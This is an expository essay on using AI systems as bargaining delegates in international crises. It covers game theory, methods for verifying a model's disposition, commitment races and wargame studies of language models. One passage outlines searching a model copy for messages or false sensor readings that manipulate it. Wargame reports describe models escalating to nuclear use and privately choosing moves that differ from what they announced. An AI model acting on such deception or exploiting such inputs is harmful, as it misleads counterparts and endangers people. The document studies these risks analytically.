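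The argument helps A less than it seems to. If a delegate costs A 5 to install and B can see that A has one, B can infer that the delegate's demand is above 35, since A would otherwise have lost by installing it. But B cannot tell a demand of 40 from one of 70, and a wrong guess means war. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that the agent's only job is to make decisions. A government may install an AI system because it works faster than officials do, and then B can infer almost nothing about the system's demand from its presence.

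In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) argue that the benefit of hidden delegation depends on whether the delegate has an incentive scheme or direct instructions, whether the players can meet again, and how likely the rival is to find out. The standing example illustrates the last factor. If A's delegate demands 70 and there is a one-in-ten chance that B learns this before making its offer, A averages 34 instead of 30, but it fights a war the other nine times. Only a government that really was indifferent between receiving 30 and fighting a war would try it.

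### A slightly blurred view

B will probably have some information about the delegate, from spies or from A itself, and some of it will be wrong. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) argued that even a slight chance of error destroys the advantage of moving first. The table uses the payoffs from Bagwell's example, as given in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016), with labels that fit a crisis. An ordinary delegate is one that shares A's preferences.

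| | B yields | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A installs a hawk | A 5, B 2 | A 3, B 1 |
| A installs an ordinary delegate | A 6, B 3 | A 4, B 4 |

If B cannot see which delegate A chose, A does better with the ordinary delegate whatever B does. A therefore chooses it, B resists, and each gets 4. If B sees A's choice perfectly, it yields to a hawk and resists an ordinary delegate, so A installs the hawk and gets 5.

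Now suppose B gets a report on the delegate that is right 99% of the time. If B were certain that A had installed a hawk, it would treat a report of an ordinary delegate as an error and yield anyway. But A could then install an ordinary delegate and get 6. So there is no equilibrium in which A is certain to install the hawk. In the only equilibrium where neither side randomizes, A installs an ordinary delegate, B resists regardless of the report, and A gets 4.

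Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on leaving out strategies that involve chance. The example also has an equilibrium in which A installs the hawk 99 percent of the time. B always yields when its report is "hawk" and yields 49 percent of the time when it is "ordinary". A averages 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. Their theory of how players choose among equilibria selects this one.

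| How often B's report is right | A's average in the equilibrium closest to full commitment |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.00 |
| 99% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 4.88 |
| 75% | 4.50 |
| 60% | 4.00 |

Small errors do little harm in this equilibrium, but below 75 percent accuracy it no longer exists, and B might as well know nothing. The threshold depends on the payoffs. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) extended the analysis to more players and found that, except for unusual payoffs, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation survives nearly unchanged when errors are small.

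Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the dispute by having 120 economics students play a similar game for five rounds, each time against a new opponent. When reports were wrong 1 percent of the time, 13 of the 20 first movers committed themselves in the first round and 19 in the fifth. When reports were wrong 10 percent of the time, the number rose from 7 to 14. The results from later rounds therefore supported van Damme and Hurkens. But a state may face only one such crisis, which makes its position more like the students' first round, when most first movers did not commit at the 10 percent error rate. The students also knew exactly how reliable the reports were, which B would not.

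Checking also takes money and effort. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that if seeing the first mover's choice has even a small cost, fully rational players in many standard games end up with the same payoffs as if the choice were invisible. If B were sure that A had installed a hawk, B would have no reason to check, and A could then install an ordinary delegate. Commitment regains its value when players are less than perfectly rational. It can also keep its value among rational players if the second mover can choose how precise a signal to buy, according to *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse 2024), which finds an equilibrium with randomised choices where this happens. Either way, A has good reason to make checking as easy and inexpensive as possible for B.

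### What a government could show its rival

Some experiments on automated threats simply tell participants that the system is confirmed to be active. A real government would have to produce evidence.

The simplest evidence is the text of the delegate's instructions, such as a rule to refuse any offer below 50. B can read this without technical help. It shows what A has told the system, but not whether the system obeys or whether A will add to the instructions later.

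Test records show how A's system has behaved. If it refused all of 300 low offers in simulated crises, and those crises were a fair sample of real ones, B could be about 95 percent confident that it would accept fewer than one such offer in 100. But nobody can draw a fair sample of future crises, and A chooses which tests to run and report. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how one state could check that another's AI systems would not start a military attack. They advise against relying on current tests, because these cannot measure what a model is inclined to do and the model's developers could corrupt them.

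A could also let the delegate handle a minor dispute while B watches, though such a demonstration is harder to stage than a test. It would show that A is willing to leave a decision to the system when little is at stake, but only if B could be sure that A's officials had not approved each step in private. Experts in Chivvis and Kavanagh's workshop had this problem when they could not tell whether a human or a machine had chosen China's actions.

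A could even give B the model's *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. B could then run as many tests as it liked, but it probably still couldn't read the delegate's demand directly from the weights. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, notes that researchers have mapped the connections between all 302 neurons of a small worm and still mostly cannot explain how it works. Someone who can interpret some of a system's decisions may still be unable to predict what it will do in a particular negotiation, especially when the other side wants to mislead. Leskelä suggests that rivals might jointly build a much more powerful system to judge whether commitments are sincere, but doubts that the gains would cover the expense. Shared weights would also let two AI delegates base their choices on each other's code.

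Even then, B could not be sure that A was using the model it had handed over. A cryptographic method called a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could partly solve this problem. A would first publish a commitment to the weights, a fingerprint that fixes them without disclosing them. A could then prove that any given decision came from running a model of the declared design, with those weights, on a stated input.

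These proofs have become practical for some models. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) report in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that one system can prove an output of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, and that another takes about 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a method that proves a calculation in pieces and merges the results into one proof, whose size does not grow with the model. But commercial AI services had not generally adopted such proofs by early 2026. *NanoZK* (2026) notes that only contracts deter a company from secretly giving customers a cheaper model than the one they paid for. Two hostile governments have no court to enforce such a contract.

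The guarantee is also narrower than B needs. Gong and colleagues explain that a proof ties an output to the weights the provider committed to, not to any outside reference model, so B would need separate evidence that the committed model was the one tested. They also show that a valid proof does not guarantee that the model did as much computing as its advertised size implies. The person checking the proof usually sees the input, which in a crisis would include A's intelligence reports. A proof covers only the calculation, so it cannot show that A's forces will follow the result or that A's officials have no way to overrule it.

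Other methods need a trusted copy of the model for comparison. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes checks in which a verifier runs the model again on the same text and compares the intermediate calculations. A dishonest provider could pass these checks by writing any text it liked and working out matching calculations afterwards. Statistical tests compare a system's outputs with the trusted copy's, and one such test could reliably detect a compressed version of a model within 300 *tokens* (words or word fragments). A delegate that speaks only in a crisis might not produce enough output to test until it was too late.

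Secure chips could show that the model in service is the one that was tested. A protected area of the processor computes a fingerprint of the weights and code and signs it with a secret key, and an inspector compares the fingerprints from testing and deployment. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered this mostly solved in principle, but they doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state and thought that replacing them might take several years. Human inspectors could substitute for some of this technology if the state allowed them in.

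In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways for states to check each other's AI: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. They found that developers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technical tools. Their plan covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, whereas a crisis delegate might run on a few machines in a military bunker, where A would be least willing to admit inspectors or let its staff give interviews.

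### Silent replacement

Suppose A overcomes all these obstacles and convinces B on Monday that its delegate demands 70. On Tuesday A installs an update, and the delegate now demands 30. The new demand is hidden from B, as in a secret contract, so the evidence from Monday no longer helps A.

If B thinks there is an even chance that A has made such a change, it can offer 30 and expect 50 on average, since it keeps 70 if the delegate is now soft and gets 30 from a war if not. B will therefore concede no more than 50, whatever demand A has published. If A could make the change instantly and freely, it would work like a veto without a penalty, and B would never offer more than 30. Koçkesen and Ok likewise conclude that delegation cannot create commitment if the principal and agent can freely renegotiate their contract at any point, even if the rival saw the original.

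With a dovish delegate, B has the opposite worry, that A will show it a system that never strikes first and then install one that does. In the earlier fear example, A has no reason to do this, because peace is worth 3 to it and a surprise attack only 2. But a state that preferred a surprise attack would gain from the switch. B has to allow for the possibility that A is such a state, so the display reassures it less.

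Even an honest update can cause this problem. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI developers often change their models between outside testing and release. They suggest cryptographic audit trails, which record every change and could show whether one model derives from another with only a few alterations. That would not be enough for a crisis delegate, because a few alterations could change its disposition. Changing its demand from 60 to 40 might require editing only one number in the instructions and none of the model's weights. The fingerprint would have to cover the instructions and the surrounding software too.

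A fingerprint that covered everything would change whenever A fixed a harmless bug, and B could not tell from the new fingerprint what A had altered. A could publish each new fingerprint some weeks before the update took effect, which would give B time to ask for new tests and prevent A from swapping the system during a short crisis. But a dangerous fault would then stay in service for those weeks unless A kept an emergency repair procedure, and B would have to trust A not to use that procedure for anything else.

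### The cost of being seen

A rival that can see a delegate's disposition has reason to believe its threats, but can also work out how to get around them. Suppose A and B are contesting territory, and A's delegate fights if B seizes more than 10 units at a time. B, knowing this, seizes exactly 10, then another 10 a month later. A human commander would probably notice the pattern. The delegate would respond to it only if its rule also covered the total seized, and B could then try something else the rule did not cover, such as a blockade.

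A rival with a copy of the model could also search for messages that exploit it. Suppose one message in 10,000, because of some odd feature of its wording, would make the delegate accept 35 instead of 70. Diplomats would be unlikely to hit on such a message during a crisis, but a program that tried 100,000 messages on the copy would almost certainly find one. A rival could not run this kind of search on a human general. An extremist group that obtained the model could search in the same way for a false sensor reading that would make the delegate attack.

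The most persuasive evidence is therefore also the most dangerous to release. Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce this conflict by letting A keep the weights secret while proving that the deployed delegate is the one that passed the tests. But the tests would have to satisfy B without revealing too much about how the delegate reacts, and if A published its rule, B would still know exactly how far it could go.

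A could instead leave the rule vague on purpose. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2013) is about a related choice that employers face when staff exploit the details of a bonus scheme. How much vagueness helps A depends on what B is trying to do.

A vague limit can work well against gradual seizures. Suppose B knows only that the delegate will fight over some seizure between 0 and 20, with every value equally likely. B now holds 50, and a war is worth 30 to it. If B seizes 10, it has an even chance of keeping 60 or going to war, which averages 45. Even seizing 2 averages only 49.8, so B does best to seize nothing. Under a published limit of 10, A would have lost 10 each time. A published limit of zero would also stop B, but it would oblige the delegate to go to war over a single lost patrol. With the vague limit, a patrol that strayed across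 a strip worth 1 would start a war one time in 20, which is still a high risk for a navigation error.

In a negotiation over the whole prize, vagueness about the delegate's demand hurts A. Suppose war would reduce B's payoff by 20, and B knows only that the delegate demands something between 50 and 70. B's best offer is 60, which the delegate accepts half the time. The other half of the time there is a war, which is worth 30 to A, so A averages 45. If A had published a demand of 50, it would have received 50 without a war. A would therefore do best to publish what its delegate will accept in a settlement and stay vague about how much encroachment it will tolerate. B would still need evidence that the vague limit existed, since a government with no limit could also claim to have one.

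## When both sides delegate

B can also appoint a hawkish delegate, and two delegates that never give way end up at war, as in the game of chicken. Governments that foresee this may still both choose hawks, because neither wants to be the one that concedes.

### Leaders who gain more from war than their countries do

Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, modelled two countries that each choose how warlike their leader will be. A war destroys part of each country's wealth, and the winner then takes part of the loser's. A leader's *bias* is the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A general who would receive 3 percent of the spoils but owns 1 percent of the country's wealth has a bias of 3. A leader with a bias of 1 is unbiased and weighs a war as the country as a whole would. Bias can also reflect a desire for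 glory or power, and it falls below 1 if a leader fears losing office after a defeat. Developers could give an AI delegate a bias by changing how heavily it weighs gains against losses.

Two unbiased leaders can always agree on a concession that avoids war, because war leaves the two sides with less in total, as in Fearon's example. This holds even if one side expects to gain from fighting. Suppose war would bring A an average gain of 5 and destroy 20 in total. B then expects to lose 25. B's leader will concede up to 25 to avoid the war, and A's leader will accept anything above 5, so they can settle.

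This works only if A keeps the peace after B has paid. Suppose A has wealth of 1 and B has 10. Each has an even chance of winning a war, war costs each a tenth of its wealth, and the winner takes a fifth of the loser's. B would pay up to 1.9 for peace. But if it paid that much, A would have 2.9 and would still gain by attacking, because its expected spoils would be 0.81 and its expected losses 0.58.

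Jackson and Morelli offer their result as one explanation of why democracies rarely fight each other, assuming that democratic leaders are less biased than dictators. By the same reasoning, democracies that gave hawkish AI systems control of their crisis decisions would put this peace at risk.

### One hawk or two

In Jackson and Morelli's main example, countries A and B each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. Each country therefore ends up with 90 on average if they fight.

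A leader expects spoils of 20 and losses of 30 from a war. The losses are the 10 that war costs plus an even chance of losing 40. A biased leader multiplies the spoils by the bias, and so wants war if the bias is above 1.5. To a leader with a bias of 3, war is worth 60 − 30 = 30. This leader also counts payments from the other country at three times their value, so a payment of 10 is as good as the war. An unbiased leader on the other side expects a net loss of 10 from a war, and will pay 10 to avoid it.

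| | B's leader is unbiased | B's leader has a bias of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A's leader is unbiased | 100 each | A 90, B 110 |
| A's leader has a bias of 3 | A 110, B 90 | war, 90 each |

The figures are what each country's ordinary citizens end up with. If both leaders are unbiased, either country can gain 10 by switching to a hawk, so at least one will switch. If both have hawks, each leader would rather fight than pay.

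War can also be an equilibrium here. When B has a hawk, A's citizens get 90 whether their unbiased leader pays or their own hawk fights, so A has no reason to switch back to the unbiased leader. Jackson and Morelli find war equilibria less plausible than peaceful ones, because a country picks a very fierce leader only if it expects the rival's leader to be too fierce to buy off. But when the only choices are a bias of 1 and a bias of 3, citizens never do worse with the hawk than with the unbiased leader, and sometimes do better.

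A slightly less hawkish leader, with a bias of 2.7, would break the tie. That leader would accept about 9, which would leave the other country with 91 if it conceded that amount and 90 if it fought.

### When the stakes are uncertain

Countries choose their leaders before they know what a future war would be worth. Jackson and Morelli add this uncertainty to the example by letting the spoils be either 40 or 60. A chooses its leader first, and B sees that choice and then picks an unbiased leader.

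B will pay at most 10 in either case, because a war still costs it 10 on average. If the spoils are 60, a leader with a bias of 3 values the war at 90 − 40 = 50 and wants a payment of 16.7, which is more than B will pay, so there is a war. A leader with a bias of 2 values it at 60 − 40 = 20 and accepts 10. If the spoils are 40, this milder leader accepts 5. Let p be the chance that the spoils are 40.

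| A's leader | A's result if spoils are 40 | A's result if spoils are 60 | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of 3 | 110 | 90, after a war | 90 + 20p |
| Bias of 2 | 105 | 110 | 110 − 5p |

The averages are equal when 25p = 20, or p = 0.8. If low spoils are less likely than that, A chooses the milder leader and there is never a war. If they are more likely, A chooses the harder leader and accepts a war whenever the spoils are high. At p = 0.9, for example, the harder leader averages 108 and the milder one 105.5, but choosing the harder leader brings a one-in-ten chance of war.

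The war happens because the leader's demand rises with the spoils, while the most B will give up does not. A's developers could avoid this by telling an AI delegate to demand 10 whatever the spoils are, which would bring A 110 in both cases. That rule would fail if war became less costly. If war cost each side only 5, B would give up no more than 5.

Krainin and Slinkman (2017), in *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, extended the model to a leader who stays in power for a long time. In their version, a country that can choose its leader always picks one biased towards war. War sometimes breaks out only after a substantial delay, and when power is uneven, a country may choose an aggressive leader who eventually takes it to war. They suggest that especially disadvantaged rebel groups might choose such leaders. If AI delegates follow the same pattern, several peaceful years under a hawkish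 system would be weak evidence that its setting was safe.

### Firms that hire aggressive managers

Companies can harm each other in a similar way. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied owners who write pay contracts for their managers. When firms compete over how much to produce, each owner rewards the manager for producing past the point where more output adds to profit.

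Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit sold earns 30 minus the two firms' total output. Two managers who maximise profit produce 10 units each, and each firm earns 100. An owner can offer a bonus that makes every unit worth 6 more to the manager than to the firm.

| | Firm B pays no bonus | Firm B pays the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A pays no bonus | 100 each | A 64, B 112 |
| Firm A pays the bonus | A 112, B 64 | 72 each |

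Each owner does better by paying the bonus whatever the other does, so both pay it and both earn 72 instead of 100. These figures exclude the cost of the bonus, which owners can offset with a lower salary. The owners are in a prisoners' dilemma, but countries are not, because a country that faces a hawk does at least as well by keeping an unbiased leader. The cases differ because overproduction only reduces profits, while two hawks destroy wealth.

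Fershtman and Judd also found that uncertainty about costs makes owners keep their managers closer to maximising profit, much as uncertain spoils can make a country choose a milder leader. When firms compete on price, owners instead pay managers less than the firm gains from an extra sale, which makes them softer competitors. If the rival's response is what matters in a crisis too, two states could both do well by appointing doves when the crisis is driven by fear, and both do badly by appointing hawks when it resembles chicken.

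### The race to commit first

Once A has appointed a hawk, B does best to appoint someone who will pay. Jackson and Morelli therefore find that if one country chooses first, it gets the outcome it likes best, so both would like to choose first.

This is the commitment race that Hammond and colleagues warn about. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who choose actions only by their consequences will want to commit as early as possible, and that this haste can end in disaster. Because such agents give in to commitments they already know about, who commits first matters less than who learns of the other's commitment before making their own.

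The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same.

In the running example, war is worth 30 to each state, so a state will accept 40 if it sees a rival's delegate demanding 60 before it has installed its own. Suppose A and B both plan to install such a delegate, and each will be ready at a random moment in the same 30 days. If it takes ten days to verify a rival's delegate, the chance that both install one before seeing the other's, and so go to war, is about 56 percent. Across all outcomes, each state averages about 39, less than the 50 it would get from an even split. If verification takes one day, the chance of war falls to about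 7 percent.

The danger therefore depends on how fast states can deploy a delegate compared with how fast they can check the disposition of a rival's. Replacing a commander usually takes a government days or weeks, and the rival can read about it in the newspapers. Installing a new AI delegate might take minutes, but convincing a rival of its disposition could take months. Faster deployment helps one state get ahead, but if both speed up and verification stays slow, most races will end in a clash.

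One possible solution is an escape clause. A could tell its delegate to demand 60 unless B has made an incompatible demand. But as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, B could exploit the clause by committing to a high demand, so each side has a reason to leave it out.

A state might also block information about its rival's commitments until it is ready to make its own, as an AI does in DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026). This could persuade the rival that committing early would have no influence. The tactic is risky because the rival may do the same.

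B could make A's head start less valuable by sometimes refusing A's demand. If A's delegate demands 60 and B accepts only two times out of three, A averages 50, which is no better than an even split. But B averages 36.7, less than the 40 it would get by always accepting, so A may doubt that B will refuse. If A demands 60 anyway and B follows its policy, the chance of war is one in three.

Haste also leaves less time for testing. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which large rewards for being first lead AI companies to cut corners on safety. Companies in the model can sometimes benefit from credibly committing to go slower, because competitors then slow down too. Mutual slowing would be harder between states racing to commit, since a state that announced a delay would be letting its rival commit first.

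### Limits on both sides' delegates

The two states could agree on how hawkish their delegates may be. In Jackson and Morelli's main example, no leader with a bias of 1.5 or less wants war. If both countries keep to that limit, neither has to pay and each keeps 100. For equally wealthy countries with even chances of winning, the limit is

1 + 2 × (cost of war ÷ spoils)

where the cost and the spoils are fractions of a country's wealth.

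An agreement that allows both sides a bias of exactly 1.5 is better than one that requires both to be unbiased, because a moderately hawkish rival removes the reward for cheating. If B's leader is unbiased, A can break the agreement by installing a hawk and collect 10 from B. But if B's leader has a bias of 1.5, B pays nothing to avoid a war, so if A cheats, it ends up fighting and gets 90.

The safe limit on bias falls as the stakes rise. If the spoils rise from 40 to 60, the limit falls to about 1.33, and two leaders with a bias of 1.5 would both want war. A limit of 1.33 would be safe at both levels, but when the spoils are 40 it would let a state that cheated gain a payment of up to about 3.

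An agreement on the dispositions of AI delegates requires each state to measure the disposition of the other's delegate, and current tests are worst at this. Limits on delegates' actions are easier to check. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) analyses commitments that others can verify afterwards from a player's actions. A ban on giving delegates control of missiles could be verified this way, but if the first visible breach is a launch, verification comes too late to prevent the harm.

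### Delegates that read each other

A delegate's behaviour could also depend on what kind of delegate it faces. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how this works for computer programs that can read each other's text. If both players in a prisoners' dilemma submit the same program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, both cooperate. A player who submits a different program loses the other's cooperation and ends up worse off.

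The same idea would work in the standing example. Suppose each state installs a program that demands 50 if the rival's program is identical and 70 if it is not. Both states then get 50. If B switches to a different program, A's program demands 70, and B gets 30 whether it concedes or fights.

Requiring an exact copy is risky in practice. If A corrected a spelling mistake in its program without telling B, the two texts would no longer match, and both delegates would demand 70. Each state would also hold a full copy of the other's program and could search it for weaknesses.

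In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) used a looser condition. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else. Each spouse does at least as well with a flexible lawyer whatever the other does, so both can hire one and cooperate. The lawyers need to know each other's type but don't need to be identical.

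Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each promise to charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices keeps both promises. Two delegates each told to demand 10 more than the other would have the same problem. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by making each device respond to the other device rather than to its choice. A referee would have to reject any rule that doesn't give a definite answer.

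Their method can even settle a dispute over something indivisible, such as an island. Each side secretly picks 1 or 2. If the numbers match, A gets the island, and otherwise B does. A side that picks at random has an even chance whatever the other does, so neither can rig the result. They don't need a trusted outsider to hold the secret numbers, because each side can publish a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, depending on its pick, and reveal the factors later. The other side cannot factor the number in practice.

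Tennenholtz, and Kalai and colleagues, prove that conditional commitments can support almost any outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure alone. In the running example, programs that give A 65 and B 35 would be as stable as programs that split the prize evenly, so the two states would still have to agree on which programs to install. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain why this can be difficult. In the game of chicken, each player may expect the other to swerve, in which case neither thinks that agreeing to toss a coin would be an improvement.

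These results also assume that each device has accurate information about the other. Kalai and colleagues leave open what partly visible devices could achieve. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* adds that being able to read a rival's decision rules may make both aggressive and cooperative commitments more credible. According to *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, most earlier work also assumes that neither side has private information. The paper proposes devices that disclose such information only under certain conditions. For example, A's delegate could reveal how much A would lose in a war only if B's delegate revealed the same about B.

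### Making a failed negotiation less harmful

States that can't agree on who should concede may still be able to agree to make a clash less destructive. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for new instructions for the delegates that leave every side at least as well off as before, however the delegates would have played. They call such a change a *safe Pareto improvement*.

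In their example, two countries both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to send an army to claim it.

| | B claims the desert | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A claims the desert | war, −3 each | A 2, B 0 |
| A holds back | A 0, B 2 | 1 each |

Each country now tells its commission to make or withhold its claim without raising an army, and to treat two competing claims as if they were as bad as war. The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both claim the desert, there is no war, and each country actually gets 1. If each commission claims the desert one time in four, both claim it one time in 16, and avoiding war in those cases raises each country's average from 0.75 to 1. Neither country needs to know these odds to see that it can't lose from the change.

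The arrangement requires instructions that are public and binding, and that apply only if the other country gives the same ones. Each country must also be sure that the other has no army ready, since one that secretly kept its army would get 5 and leave the other with −5. If the commissions are AI systems, there is also a risk that B's system could work out that a clash is harmless and always claim the desert. A's system would still treat a clash as a war and hold back, so B would get 2 every time. A therefore has to verify that B's system still treats a clash as a war, even though B's government knows it is harmless.

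The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a version in which the two sides bargain as before but accept the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. Suppose both delegates in the running example demand 60, and the winner of the simulation takes the whole prize. Each state gets 50 on average, instead of the 30 it would get from a real war. But the loser gets nothing, so it could do better by starting a real war. If the simulation gave the winner 70 and the loser 30, the average would still be 50, and the loser would gain nothing by fighting.

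A harmless clash can also encourage bolder demands. If failed talks are worth 50 to A, its leaders have less reason to keep their delegate's demand down to 60. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests that a state should join such an arrangement only if joining would not change the rival's demands. To check this, the state would have to establish what the rival's delegate would have done had the state not joined, which is harder than inspecting what the delegate does. The group is studying whether some designs could work without this check.

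*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that make their usual demands and renegotiate if those demands are incompatible. Each program then proposes a less harmful outcome and accepts it if the rival proposes the same one. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that, under certain assumptions about each side's beliefs, both sides would choose such programs, and neither would do worse than if it had conceded fully. If two states each demanded 60 out of 100, for example, each would get at least 40.

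Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that payments make improvements of this kind possible in many more games. In their version of chicken, each player loses 9 in a crash and gets 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second player can also concede outright, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The players first write "dare" or "swerve" on paper. Unless both write "dare", the second player concedes and the first pays the second part of the 8. The payment is 3 if only the first player writes "dare", which leaves them with 5 and 3, and 5 if only the second does, which leaves them with 3 and 5. If both write "swerve", the payment is 4 and each gets 4 instead of 3. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash five times in 12 and swerve otherwise, so each loses 2 on average instead of 9. States would have to trust each other to make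 the payments and to obey the lottery, even when it required them to fight.

All of these arrangements have to be in place before the delegates commit themselves, because a delegate whose instructions forbid it to reconsider can't later agree to a simulated war or a renegotiation. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that hasty early commitments could rule out such agreements. A government trying to install its delegate first would be especially likely to make this mistake, because its leaders may see any clause that allows the delegate to renegotiate as a weakness the rival could exploit.

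## Whether AI models have stable dispositions

All these arrangements assume that a delegate set to demand 60 will still demand 60 when the crisis comes. Ordinary software could do this with a few lines of code that refuse every offer below 60. But a delegate is mainly useful for judgements that nobody can reduce to a rule, such as whether a promised withdrawal is genuine or a troop movement is only an exercise. A government would probably give those judgements to a *language model*, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights and on the exact text it receives.

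Ordinary training leaves a model with a default tendency, and its owner may also install a disposition on purpose. Most of the evidence is about defaults. Researchers put commercial models in charge of states in *wargames*, simulated conflicts in which each side chooses its moves, and record how far the models escalate.

### Wargames between models

In an early test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had each of five models play eight nations for 14 simulated days. All five models, which are now long out of date, escalated in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons.

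Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, 329 turns in all. On each turn, each player publicly announced a move and privately chose one, which could be different. Payne scored the 30 available moves from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war), with 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons and 850 for threatening a strategic nuclear strike. The players saw descriptions of the moves but not the scores. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline the players knew about.

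| | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2: median peak escalation | 175 | 900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: median peak escalation | about 850 | about 850 |

A rival would have found GPT-5.2 very hard to predict. In one game with a deadline, it mostly held back for 18 turns, sometimes threatening more than it did. On the last turn it chose a large nuclear campaign, scored at 725. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted a conventional attack, citing the gap between GPT-5.2's threats and its actions. In the standing example, a delegate like this would keep accepting 30 and then fight over the same offer as a deadline approached. If B relied on the delegate's record, it would offer 30 and end up at war. The games with a deadline are probably the better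 guide, because a crisis by definition leaves little time to respond.

Claude's peak was much steadier, and it never chose all-out nuclear war. But its announcements were a poor guide to its actions. When it acted at a level below 200, it did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. Between 200 and 500, it went further than announced 70 percent of the time.

Some differences between models look stable. Each model played both states, one led by a cautious president and the other by a risk-taking premier, and kept its style on both sides. Payne also saw parallels with an earlier tournament of simple cooperation games, in which previous versions from the same companies made nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's model was ruthless there too, and OpenAI's was excessively cooperative.

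Eight of the 30 moves were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any. The mildest move any model made was a return to the starting line, in 6.9 percent of choices. A delegate that never concedes would be useless as a commitment device, because B must be able to secure peace by meeting the delegate's demand. However, the game's rules explain at least part of the absence of concessions. Territory went to whichever side escalated more on each turn. A game could end in victory, surrender, mutual destruction or at the turn limit, but not in a negotiated settlement, so the players had no equivalent of an offer of 60 to accept.

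Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped up conflict, which would be a problem for any state hoping to deter a rival with a credible AI delegate. The evidence is three games in which a model played a copy of itself. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, but they played all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts. Two copies of Gemini rated each other's credibility as low and reached the nuclear level on the first turn. The two high-credibility games, one fast and one very slow, can't show that credibility speeds up conflict. They fit the simpler view that the outcome depends on what each side is credibly expected to do.

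Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models would soon replace the ones tested. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so the scenarios may have caused some of the change in GPT-5.2. The simulation also included random accidents that replaced a player's move with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of such an accident. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the charts count these accidents as the model's choices. The median peaks in the table may therefore overstate how far the models chose to escalate.

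### The model or the game

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected to find similar escalation but at first did not. Their players had no assigned goals and could describe any move they liked. In the first version, two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The players again avoided war when one state, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only when the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

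Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, had earlier blamed the models' training text, which they consider "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies". League and Dawson suggest that the goals of the game matter more than the model's disposition, but they ran each version only a few times and admit that this is too few to settle the question.

If they are right, A could set its delegate's disposition largely by choosing the delegate's goal. But A would have to choose very carefully, because even a government that did not intend a nuclear war might instruct its delegate to settle a dispute on that government's terms.

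### One question, five answers

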